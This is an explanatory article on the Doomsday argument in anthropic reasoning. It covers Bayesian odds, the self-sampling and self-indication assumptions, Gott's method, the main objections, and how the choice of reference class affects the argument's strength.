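# The Doomsday argument under self-sampling, and whether strong evidence makes the prior on extinction irrelevant

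## Priors, evidence and one's place among observers

The Doomsday argument uses probability theory to reason about how many people will ever live, based on the place of people now alive in the order of all human births. Most writers on the argument estimate that about 60 billion people came before us, though other estimates run to about 110 billion. Our place is unremarkable if humanity dies out within the next century or two, but if humanity spreads through the galaxy and trillions more people follow, we belong to a tiny group at the very beginning. Supporters conclude that an early end is more likely than evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids would suggest.

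The debate often returns to two questions. The first is whether being born early is evidence that humanity will end early. The second is whether a reasoner with plenty of evidence about the world still depends on the probability of extinction it started with. Answering one does not settle the other, since someone could hold that being born early is powerful evidence and also that the starting probability stops mattering once a reasoner has learned enough.

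The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s. Accounts often cite Carter (1983), a Royal Society paper on the anthropic principle, but *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* makes clear that the examples in the printed paper concern other matters. The philosopher John Leslie, who knew of Carter's idea only by rumour, published the first version in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen had one in the 1980s, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), allows that Nielsen may have picked up the idea second-hand.

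Strictly, the argument concerns numbers of people, not dates. In *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, a 2004 talk, Carter concluded that the people born into our civilisation in the future are unlikely to greatly outnumber those born so far. He said this could come about through a catastrophe fairly soon, or through a gradual decline in population that would have to begin even sooner but could last much longer.

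### Bayes' rule in odds and in bits

Both questions turn on how evidence changes a probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. If one hypothesis has a probability of 5% and its only rival has 95%, the odds are 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

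The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Bostrom illustrates the rule with two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a ball at random from it. The ball is number 7. The chance of drawing it was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the likelihood ratio is 100,000 in favour of the small urn. The odds that the chosen urn is the small one therefore rise from 1 to 1 to 100,000 to 1, a probability of 99.999%.

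Large ratios are easier to handle in bits. A bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, and k bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power k. Ball number 7 provides about 16.6 bits in favor of the small urn. Suppose a lottery had chosen the urn instead of a coin, and the small urn had only one chance in a million of being picked. The prior odds would be about 20 bits against it, and drawing the ball would leave it a little over 3 bits short of even odds, at about 1 to 10. The same evidence makes the small urn nearly certain if a coin chose the urn, but leaves it improbable if the lottery did.

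The same arithmetic applies to opinions about extinction. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) wrote that he was at first inclined to put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the Doomsday argument led him to raise it to 40%. His odds rose from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 13. This is equivalent to between three and four bits of evidence, far less than the ball provides in the urn case.

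### Where the starting odds come from

The starting prior on human extinction is the probability a reasoner would assign to it before learning anything about the world. A coin or a lottery fixes the starting odds for the urns, but no comparable mechanism fixes this prior. In *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, Carlsmith (2022) treats the source of such priors as an open question, though he leans towards favouring simpler hypotheses.

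The best-known way of making that preference exact is the universal prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It covers every computer program that could generate the data and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times more probable, and ten bits of evidence for the rival make the two equally probable. Much of the debate about starting priors concerns a powerful inductor, an idealised reasoner that considers a very wide range of hypotheses, such as all of these programs, and updates correctly on a great deal of data. No real computer could carry out the whole calculation. The idealisation matters because reasoners with different starting priors can come to agree when they share enough evidence, which is called washing out. Mathematicians have proved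 that this happens under certain conditions. However, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence, because of the multiplication rule.

### Counting oneself among observers

A person's birth rank, n, is their position in the order of all human births, and N is the total number of people who will ever live. To use n as evidence about N, one needs the probability of having rank n if the total is N. This probability was easy to find in the urn case because somebody drew a ball at random, but no such draw gave us our birth ranks.

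The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all actual observers, past, present and future, in one's reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself. Bostrom introduces the rule in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* with a world of a hundred cubicles, each holding one person. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. A person who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 90% confident of being in a blue one, even if no lottery assigned people to cubicles.

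In the cubicles example, the number of people is certain. The problem is harder when that number is in doubt, as it is for humanity. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another of Bostrom's chapters, gives a simple example. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, it makes either one room with a black-bearded man inside, or two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone in them knows how the machine works. You wake up in a room. How likely is it that the machine made only one room?

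Under SSA the probability of a single room is 1/2, because the coin is fair and you have learned nothing else. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain if there is one room, but had a probability of 1/2 if there are two, since you could have been either man. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so the probability of a single room rises to 2/3.

A second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), changes the first step. Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Two rooms hold twice as many observers as one, so in the dark the probability of a single room is 1/3. Seeing the black beard then doubles the odds of a single room, as before, and brings the probability back to 1/2.

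Carlsmith gives both rules a general form. Take the probability of each hypothesis on the evidence about the world, and multiply it as follows:

- SSA: by the number of observers who share your evidence, divided by the number of observers in the reference class
- SIA: by the number of observers who share your evidence

Dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities again. Once the lights are on, exactly one man has a black beard on either outcome, so SIA leaves the coin's odds alone. SSA does not, because that man is the whole reference class on one outcome and half of it on the other. (Bostrom describes SIA as an addition to SSA, while Carlsmith treats the two as rivals. In this example the numbers come out the same.)

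Having a black beard is like having an early birth rank, because somebody has that trait whether the population is small or large. Under SSA, having the trait is evidence for the small population. SIA raises the prior probability of the large population enough to cancel that evidence, which is why Bostrom writes that adopting SIA would destroy the Doomsday argument.

In Carlsmith's version, only SSA needs a reference class, and the choice of class can affect the answer. Bostrom replaces the white-bearded man with a rock. A man who finds himself in the first room now could not have found himself in the second, because a rock is not an observer. His position is certain whichever way the coin lands, so it gives him no evidence about the coin, and his credence should stay at 1/2. The credence he should have therefore depends on whether the thing in the other room would belong to the reference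 class, even though he knows he is not that thing.

### Three probabilities called "the prior"

Writers on the Doomsday argument use "prior" for three probabilities, which differ in how much evidence they already take into account. The last column below gives the probability that the total number of people is 200 billion rather than 200 trillion, the only two possibilities in Bostrom's simplified example.

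| Probability | Evidence already counted | Single room | Smaller human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prior | None | Whatever you believed before anyone described the machine | Whatever you believed before learning about the world |
| Ordinary estimate | Evidence about risks and the world, but not your own place in it | 1/2 | 5%, for illustration |
| Probability just before birth rank (or beard colour) is used | The same, plus whatever your existence counts for | 1/2 under SSA, 1/3 under SIA | 5% under SSA, about 0.005% under SIA |

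Even the starting prior has no single agreed meaning. Carlsmith uses the philosophers' term "ur prior" for it, and Meacham notes in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that authors interpret rules based on such priors differently. Some take an ur-prior to be the beliefs of a person with no evidence, some the beliefs a person actually had first, and others that person's standards for weighing evidence.

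The ordinary estimate, such as Leslie's 5%, is the most familiar of the three. Leslie called his figure a "guesstimate" and supported it with a survey of nuclear war, engineered disease, ozone loss, runaway warming and some stranger possibilities from high-energy physics.

The probability one would assign just before learning one's birth rank is odd, because hardly anyone can ever have held it. A person who knows enough about nuclear weapons to estimate the danger from them also knows roughly when they live, and so roughly how many people came before. One therefore has to ask what it would be reasonable to believe given all of one's evidence except birth rank. This causes no problem in the urn case, because a person could easily draw the ball a minute before looking at it. For birth rank, Bostrom finds it unclear whether anyone can describe a suitable state of partial ignorance, and he considers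 this an unresolved issue in the argument. Carlsmith instead starts by counting only the fact that somebody, somewhere, has your evidence, and then uses SSA or SIA to account for the further fact that this somebody is you.

People who use "prior" for different rows of the table can seem to disagree when they do not. Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability for the smaller total and another starts with 50%, and both arrive at 5% after studying the same large body of evidence about risks. One of them says that the prior no longer matters. A defender of SSA replies that it matters a great deal, because for these two totals SSA multiplies the odds of the smaller one by 1,000, which would raise 5% to about 98% but one in a million only to about 0.1%. Both are right, because the first means the starting prior, which no longer affects the result, and the second means the ordinary estimate,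 which still does. They may still disagree about the factor of 1,000. The evidence about risks doesn't change this factor, which comes from the two totals, the rule of self-location and the reference class.

The published literature can cause the same confusion. The physicist Ken Olum, a defender of SIA, concludes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) that the chance of humanity dying out quickly is just the "prior chance". He means the ordinary estimate, based on one's assessment of the various possible disasters. A reader who took him to mean the starting prior would think he was telling people to ignore everything they know about nuclear war. Carter uses "a priori probability" for something in none of the three rows, the even weighting over comparable observers from which SSA's likelihood ratio comes.

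Some disagreements remain after the terms are clarified. Gott's version of the argument calculates a range for how long humanity will last directly from our position so far, without a prior estimate based on ordinary evidence, and Bostrom rejects it for that reason. Gott had used the same method to predict Stonehenge's future from its age. Bostrom replies that if you belonged to a gang that planned to blow up the stones tonight, you would have evidence about their future that this method leaves out.

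## The case for the argument from self-sampling

Leslie presented the argument by comparing a person's place in history under two possible futures. If humanity settles the galaxy, a person alive today might be among the first 0.00001% of all humans. If humanity is about to die out, the same person is quite ordinary, because the population has grown so fast that, on Leslie's figures, up to 30% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. In a passage reprinted in *The Doomsday Argument*, he wrote that people should assume their place in history is "fairly typical rather than highly untypical" unless they have reason to believe otherwise.

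Leslie's principle doesn't quantify how much being typical should count, but SSA does. If N people will ever live and all of them belong to your reference class, your probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N. Almost everything controversial in the argument is in this step, since the rest is Bayes' rule.

### Two possible totals

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, works through the simplest case, in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. After considering meteors, nuclear war and other dangers, you still feel fairly optimistic, so you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. You then take into account that your birth rank is about 60 billion.

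1. Your ordinary estimate puts the odds of the smaller total at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. Under SSA, your probability of having this birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion.
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total, or about 10 bits. This is the birth-rank factor.
4. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 19 by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1. The smaller total now has a probability of about 98%.

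The exact figure of 60 billion barely matters here. Somebody with a rank of 5 billion or 150 billion would get the same factor of 1,000, because under SSA every rank up to 200 billion is equally probable on a given total. But a rank of 201 billion would rule out the smaller total.

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) presents an argument, based on a case from Leslie, that birth rank is evidence about how many people will ever live. A person in an isolation chamber has forgotten their birth rank and considers a small total and a large total equally likely. If they learned that their rank was higher than the small total, they would know that the large total was correct. Learning instead that their rank fits both totals must therefore make the small total more probable. Otherwise, the evidence could only ever move their opinion toward the large total, and a bookmaker could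 offer them a set of bets on which they were sure to lose.

This settles the direction of the shift for anyone in the chamber, but it assumes that they consider the two totals equally likely before learning their rank. A supporter of SIA would say that they should already consider the larger total much more likely.

Bostrom also defends SSA with an argument from cosmology. Some theories describe a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere in it. If the evidence were only that someone had measured a certain strength of gravity, no measurement could count against such a theory. Yet cosmologists routinely test these theories. They can do so if the evidence is that *we* made the measurement and its probability is the fraction of observers who would make it according to the theory. SSA lets us use that fraction as the probability. This is a good reason to want such a rule,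 though not necessarily SSA, since SIA also lets a rare observation count against a theory when its rival implies the same number of observers.

### The general formula

In reality there are far more than two possible totals. Let p(N) be the probability that N people will ever live, according to your ordinary estimate. SSA multiplies the probability of each total by 1/N and eliminates any total smaller than your own rank n:

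probability of N, given rank n ∝ p(N)/N for N ≥ n, and zero for N < n

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For any two totals of at least n, the formula gives the same factor as before, the larger total divided by the smaller.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* compares this formula with a more modest inference. Your birth rank proves that at least n people will live, and you could update on that fact alone. If you already gave no weight to totals below 60 billion, that update would not change your opinion about N, so the whole Doomsday shift comes from dividing by N.

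Where the argument ends up depends on p(N). A popular choice is the "vague" prior, which makes p(N) proportional to 1/N and is supposed to assume as little as possible. It gives every doubling of the total the same weight, so a total between 100 and 200 billion is as probable as one between 100 and 200 trillion. After SSA divides by N, the probabilities are proportional to 1/N². Adding up the probabilities of all totals above some figure Z then gives a very simple result:

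probability that N is greater than Z = n/Z

If Z is 20n, the probability is 1/20, or 5%. With 60 billion people born so far, this means a 5% chance that more than 1.2 trillion people will ever live.

One difficulty is that the weights in the vague prior add up to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) notes that people who use this prior generally defend it by pointing out that the probabilities they end up with add up to 1.

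The 5% also depends heavily on the prior. The table below compares three priors that all place N between 60 billion and 200 trillion, which avoids infinite weights. SSA applies the same factors to each.

| Prior on N | Chance that N exceeds 1.2 trillion, before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/N | 63% | 5% |
| Proportional to 1/√N | 94% | 21% |
| Equal for every N | 99.4% | 63% |

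Someone who starts from the last row and accepts every step of the argument still thinks that humanity will probably pass 1.2 trillion births. Leslie himself stressed that the argument shifts probabilities towards smaller totals, but that a person who was extremely confident in a long future may remain fairly confident. He took this as a reason to try harder to prevent disasters, since those efforts would improve the ordinary estimate.

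Neglecting this distinction leads to odd conclusions. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the argument, objected in 1998 that a person who applied it to the minutes of their own life should expect to die before they finished reading the critics' article. Bostrom answers in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the ordinary probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, so even a large shift would leave it small. (He also thinks that the shift should not apply here at all, because we already know a good deal about how long other people live.)

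Converting a number of births into a date requires a further assumption about population. Under the vague prior, there is a 75% chance that fewer than 180 billion more people will be born. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, 180 billion births would take 1,200 years. With a much smaller population, they could take far longer.

### Gott's version

Gott's method predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime. There is a 95% chance that you have arrived during the middle 95% of that lifetime. At the start of this stretch, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, it is 1/39 as long. Gott concludes with 95% confidence that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

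In 1969 Gott applied this method to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The method gives the wall between about 0.2 and 312 more years, and it fell 20 years later. For a human species 200,000 years old, it predicts between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. If each person is equally likely to be the one doing the reasoning, one should count births instead of years. With 60 billion births so far, the method predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. He put the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion.

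When one counts births, Gott's method gives the same answers as SSA with the vague prior. His upper limit corresponds to a total of 40n, and the formula n/Z gives a 2.5% chance of exceeding it, as his method does. So Gott implicitly uses a prior that ignores everything we know about the dangers to humanity, which is Bostrom's main reason for rejecting Gott's version of the argument. Gott accepts that the method has limits, and says that one shouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Bostrom replies that if the method works only when we have no other relevant information, it can't tell us about human survival, because we have plenty of information about that.

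His second reason is that Gott's calculation leaves out some evidence. If you might have visited the site before the Wall went up or after it came down, finding the Wall standing is some evidence that it lasts a long time.

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober compares Gott's method with how long things actually last. Gott had also applied the method to the Soviet Union, which Sober treats as about 50 years old in 1969. The method implies that one in forty repressive regimes of that age will survive more than another 1,950 years, but Sober expects the true proportion to be far lower. He argues that a correct prediction, such as the one for the Berlin Wall, proves little because the predicted range is so wide. Relying on it is like testing whether a coin is fair by checking that a hundred tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads.

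Sober does report one case in which the method seems to work. Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals on Broadway in 1993, and 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002. Gott's observation fell in the first half of the run for 20 of those 38 shows and in the second half for 18, which is about what one would expect from a random moment. Sober concludes that evidence is needed to establish which kinds of things behave this way. Leslie's version is less exposed to this criticism, because p(N) can include anything known about how long species or civilisations last.

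### One sample, and an improbable one

Korb and Oliver also argued that a single observation is far too small a sample to change anyone's mind about the size of a population. Yet in the urn example, a single ball was enough to make the small urn nearly certain. Korb and Oliver accepted that calculation but thought it depended on having only two hypotheses. Bostrom replied that a single observation can be decisive however many hypotheses there are. For example, finding that your birth rank was 200 billion would rule out every smaller total.

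Korb and Oliver's own figures show a substantial shift. They considered totals up to 2,048 billion, all equally likely, for a person with a birth rank of 60 billion. The expected total is about 1,054 billion before taking the rank into account and 562 billion after. (Bostrom gives the first figure as 994 billion, which is the average number of people still to be born.) Korb and Oliver pointed out that considering larger populations can raise the expected total without limit. Bostrom answers that this would be a strange way to become safe, since people who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could then have calmed themselves by adding more optimistic hypotheses to their list.

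A related objection is that our birth rank shouldn't surprise us, because everyone has some rank and any particular rank is very improbable if many people will live. The argument doesn't depend on surprise. A rank of 60 billion is extremely improbable on both of Bostrom's totals, but it is 1,000 times more probable on the smaller one, and under Bayes' rule only that ratio affects how much the odds shift. If the rank were equally improbable on both totals, it would not be evidence for either.

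### Nobody drew us from an urn

Sober accepts that the shift follows if we may treat our place in history as a random sample, but he sees no reason to treat it that way. He accepts urn models where there is a chance process to model. Leslie had defended them with the example of a person on a small island who is hit by an arrow and wonders whether someone aimed at them. Sober points out that an archer either aims or shoots at random, and each possibility gives a definite probability of a hit, whereas no comparable process assigned people to their places in human history.

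Sober also believes that the assumption is false, and proposes a way to test it. Suppose one person had belonged to many equally old, surviving species at different times. If their membership were like a random sample, the species they belonged to earlier should tend to die out earlier. Nobody can run that test, so Sober uses organisations instead. He joined a society of coin collectors as a child, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and the American Philosophical Association later. If the organisations were equally old, Leslie's reasoning would imply that the coin collectors will disband first and the philosophers last. Sober sees no such tendency in organisations, magazines or cities, though he treats this general pattern as obvious and gives no data. He would expect the tendency only if joining an organisation started a process that later destroyed it.

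Bostrom answers that SSA is a rule for what credence, or degree of belief, to give one statement assuming another is true. It makes no claim about how people came to be where they are. In the example of the machine that makes one or two bearded men, nobody shuffles the men between the rooms, yet in the dark it seems reasonable to give yourself only an even chance of having a black beard if there are two of you. That credence is enough for SSA to produce the shift when the lights come on. Learning more about yourself, such as your family tree or your genome, makes no difference unless it bears on how the coin landed.

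On this answer, the test with organisations doesn't count against SSA, because Sober chose when to join the sailing club and SSA implies nothing about the dates of such choices. But it also means that defenders of SSA can't cite Gott's success on Broadway as support. They have to show that these credences are reasonable without any random process, and for that they rely mostly on thought experiments and the appeal to cosmology.

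Defenders of the argument can also point to how many people would guess correctly by reasoning this way. If every human guessed that they were not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% would be right. A Cro-Magnon who made this guess would have been wrong, but Bostrom regards him as one of the unlucky 10%. However, the figure is the same whether humanity's total turns out to be small or large, so we can't use it alone to compare the two possibilities. Bostrom acknowledges that the overall record of SSA is harder to assess when the total is in doubt, as it is in the Doomsday argument.

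### Does the future have to affect the past?

SSA can make people's plans seem to control events they cannot influence. In one of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so the couple resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has about a one in ten thousand chance.

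Suppose that having a child would lead to a total of two billion people. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only humans ever, and Adam is certain to be one of the first two. If it does not come, SSA gives him a one in a billion chance of being one of the first two. Combining this likelihood ratio of a billion with the prior odds of 10,000 to 1 against the deer appearing gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 that it will appear.

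Bostrom denies that Adam's decision summons the deer, though it appears to. He compares the decision to a barometer, whose fall indicates rain without causing it. If Adam and Eve had made such a plan, he argues, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam's expectation of a deer would have been reasonable but wrong, because the first two people in a history of billions are in a very unusual position. An observer outside Adam's reference class who knew of the plan would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in ten thousand.

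Bostrom gives the same reply in a case that humans might one day attempt. In 2100, a world government tries to prevent dangerous gamma-ray bursts by resolving to found many new space colonies if any occur. Adopting the plan would give the government a reason to expect no bursts, but it would not affect the stars. This reply answers the objection about causation, but Adam is still confident of something he knows to be a ten-thousand-to-one chance, and many people find that confidence hard to accept in itself.

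*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection about causation. Its author holds that nobody can draw a random sample from all humans until humanity is extinct, because until then nobody knows who all the humans will be. He thinks that reasoning as if one were such a sample uses information from the future. One commenter objected that the statement "I am in the first 10% of people" will be false for 90% of everyone who ever lives, and asked why that should not affect how one reasons about one's own case.

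Another commenter described a town where half the shops never close and half open from nine to five. Every shop gives its customers numbered tickets, starting from 1 when it opens. If you walk into a shop at random and get ticket 20, you have some evidence that it will close at five, even though its future closing has no effect on which ticket you get.

The commenters have the stronger argument. Under SSA, you compare how probable your birth rank would be if the total were 200 billion with how probable it would be if the total were 200 trillion. You can do this without knowing which total is correct, just as you can do the urn calculation without knowing how many balls are in the chosen urn. But the shop example is weaker support than it might seem, because the customer really did choose a shop at random.

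The post's stronger objection doesn't depend on causation. There is certain to be a 100-billionth person whether 101 billion people or quintillions will ever live. The existence of somebody with roughly our birth rank is therefore no evidence for either total over the other. This is the modest inference from earlier, in which birth rank only rules out totals that are too small.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches the same result with a more careful argument. It treats a person's birth rank as one of the details that make her who she is. Given that at least that many people are born, the probability that the person with that rank has all her other characteristics doesn't depend on how many people come later. If we instead leave her rank out of the description, she could occupy any of N positions, where N is the total number of people ever born, so the probability that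 she exists is multiplied by N. Learning her rank then divides it by N, and the two factors cancel. Defenders of SSA reject the multiplication because they think your existence doesn't favour a larger population. They keep the division, which produces the Doomsday shift.

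## Which reference classes make the argument work

Defenders of SSA who keep the division by N still have to decide whom N counts, because the rule doesn't specify that your reference class is humanity. Provided that exactly one member has your birth rank in either future, your probability of being that member is 1 divided by the size of the class. The birth-rank factor is therefore a ratio of two sizes:

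birth-rank factor = size of the class if humanity lasts ÷ size of the class if humanity ends early

The extra people in a long future shift the probability toward a smaller total number of people only if they belong to the reference class. The table below applies the formula to Bostrom's two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion people, with a prior probability of 5% for the smaller one.

| Reference class | Size if humanity ends early | Size if humanity lasts | Factor | 5% becomes |
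|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 98% |
| Humans without technological alteration, if everyone after the 200 billionth birth is altered | 200 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 5% |
| People alive at your own time | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 | 5% |
| People who have considered the argument, if one in 1,000 people does so from now on | 140 million | 200 billion | about 1,400 | 99% |
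| People who have considered the argument, if interest soon dies out in either future | the same | the same | 1 | 5% |
| All observers anywhere, if 10^15 live elsewhere | 1,000.2 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 1.2 | 6% |

The result for unaltered humans depends on when the alteration happens. If people began implanting computers in their brains only after two trillion births, the class would be ten times larger in the long future than in the short one, and the probability of the short future would rise from 5% to about 34%. *The Doomsday Argument* points out that a class like this also changes the conclusion. An early place among unaltered humans is evidence that the class will end before it grows vastly larger, but it could end because our descendants turn into something else, not because they go extinct.

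If the reference class contains only people alive at your own time, the Bayes factor is 1, because the class excludes the future people whose number differs between the two hypotheses. Anyone who adopts this class therefore assumes from the start that birth rank is not evidence about how long humanity will last.

The argument's strength also depends on where the class starts. *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), a LessWrong post, raises the question of whether each of us could equally have been a Neanderthal or a *Homo erectus*. Evolution is gradual, so there is no obvious first human. Adding 200 billion earlier members to both totals would roughly halve the factor, to about 500.

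The statistician Radford Neal uses similar cases against the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If the class includes any ape that is clever enough, the argument implies that research into whether apes can learn language should change our estimate of our chances of colonising the galaxy. In another example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and archaeologists discover that 100 billion more people lived in ancient China than anyone had supposed. The smaller total becomes 200 billion, and the factor by which the argument favours it falls from 1,000 to 500. A defender of SSA could accept this result, since a larger past population makes our position less unusually early if humanity lasts. The ape example is harder to accept, because the research would change only our view of who belongs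 in the class.

### People who have considered the argument

One possible reference class is people who have thought about the Doomsday argument, since only they ask the question. The factor then depends on how popular the argument will be. If a fixed share of all future people consider it, the factor is slightly larger than for the class of all humans, because almost none of the first 60 billion people belong to the narrower class. If people soon lose interest whatever happens to humanity, there is no shift towards extinction. An early place in the class would then be evidence only that the discussion will stop, as *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* points out.

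A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), replied to this. If humanity survives for thousands of years, people will probably return to the argument from time to time, perhaps in courses that teach it as a misuse of Bayes' theorem. People reading it now would then be unusually early after all.

In 1997, P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne used Gott's method to apply the Doomsday argument to itself. The method gives an idea that has lasted 22 years only about a 4% chance of lasting another 500, and a species that has lasted 200,000 years about a 0.25% chance of dying out in the same period. It therefore gives humanity about a 95% chance of outliving the Doomsday argument. Landsberg and Dewynne took this to mean that somebody will refute the argument, so if the method is sound, the argument is probably wrong.

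The last step is weak, because people may stop discussing an argument when they have all accepted it or when it bores them, and neither would make it false. Leslie's version is also less vulnerable to this objection than Gott's, because it can use what we know about how long philosophical arguments usually last.

*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (Gwern, 2025) jokingly applies Gott's method to mentions of the Doomsday argument on LessWrong. Gwern counted 44 in the forum's first 16 years. The method gives a median of 44 more, which would take until 2041 at the same rate, and a 95% interval of 1 to 1,716 more. Alexey Turchin had earlier calculated a similar date, 2043, for the disappearance of the class of people who take the argument seriously. Gwern notes that the first reply to the post can't repeat the calculation, because it would not come at a random time.

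### Observers elsewhere

The widest class contains every observer, including any on other planets. Bostrom thinks the case for SSA supports a class that includes intelligent aliens, at least if they are not too different from us. He says the thought experiments work just as well if some of the people in them are given antennas.

Let A be the number of observers elsewhere, and suppose that it is the same however long humanity lasts. The class then has A + N members, and your evidence has two parts:

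1. You are human. The probability of this is N/(A + N), which is higher if humanity lasts.
2. You have your particular birth rank among humans. Given that you are human, the probability of this is 1/N, which is higher if humanity ends early.

Multiplying the two gives 1/(A + N). The factor in favour of an early end is therefore:

birth-rank factor = (A + N_late) / (A + N_early)

N_late is the human total if humanity lasts, and N_early is the total if it ends early. If nobody lives elsewhere, the factor is 1,000 as before. If A is 10^15, five times the larger human total, the factor is about 1.2. Being human then favours the larger total by a factor of about 830, which nearly cancels the factor of 1,000 from birth rank.

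The formula that seems to neutralise the argument assumes that you know A. If you don't, SSA also treats the fact that you are human as evidence about A. Neal imagines someone who thinks there may be 10^16 intelligent beings on Jupiter, compared with 10^12 humans. Under SSA, this person should divide the odds that the Jupiter beings exist by about 10,000, because if they did exist he would almost certainly have been one of them.

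The same effect restores most of the Doomsday shift. Suppose that, before using SSA, you think A is equally likely to be zero or 10^15. SSA then makes you nearly certain that we are alone, and the probability of the smaller human total goes back up to about 98%. Even if you had been 99% sure that the 10^15 observers existed, the probability of the smaller total would rise to about 75%. You can therefore use observers elsewhere to avoid the argument's conclusion only if you have extremely strong evidence that they exist.

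Neal adds a proviso on whether other species share our uncertainty about extinction. Suppose you know that of every 100 intelligent species, 5 end after 200 billion births and 95 reach 200 trillion. Each has a member with your birth rank, and 5 of those 100 individuals belong to short-lived species, so your probability of belonging to one is still 5%.

Now suppose you don't know how species usually fare. You give a probability of 5% to the hypothesis that they all end after 200 billion births, perhaps because advanced technology always destroys its inventors, and 95% to the hypothesis that they all reach 200 trillion. The number of observers with your rank is the same on both hypotheses, but the class is 1,000 times larger on the second, so your rank again favors the first by the full factor of 1,000. The argument now applies to intelligent species in general, and to ours unless we have evidence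 that we are an exception.

Bostrom argues that appealing to other species does not solve an old problem for the argument, which is that everyone who can estimate the risks already knows their birth rank. He considers a person who comes to believe that a million species like ours exist, and so has no idea of their rank among all observers. The person later learns that humans are alone and that their overall rank is about 60 billion. Bostrom denies that they must now accept the shift, because they knew all along that they were about the 60 billionth human. Even before learning that humans are alone, they could reasonably have considered only overall ranks that fit this fact.

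### Leslie's tolerance and its critics

Leslie thought the choice of reference class mattered little. One of his reasons was that the argument can warn us about the next few centuries, and he saw little chance that people would by then have transferred human thought to machines that anyone would call human. Bostrom answered that many people who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

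Leslie also held that you may choose the reference class to suit your question. Suppose you want to know how many red balls are in an urn. Red shades into orange, but you can decide where to draw the line, check whether the ball you drew counts as red, and calculate as usual. Similarly, Leslie thought you could either count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human or leave them out.

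*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) defends a similar view with an analogy. Suppose you rank everyone by how far north they were born, and know nothing about what lies north of your own birthplace. Simpson was born at about 56°N and could count himself among all humans, Europeans, Scots or people born in the same hospital. In each class, the number of people born further south than him is a reasonable estimate of the number born further north. The estimates differ because they concern different groups, so Simpson sees no problem in having many classes. The paper then develops a version of the Doomsday argument based on uncertainty about other civilisations.

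He does rule out classes defined after the fact by a nearby landmark. Few of the world's people were born between the Mediterranean and Scotland, but this is no reason to think that few live north of Scotland. Likewise, he says, one shouldn't predict an imminent apocalypse from the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons.

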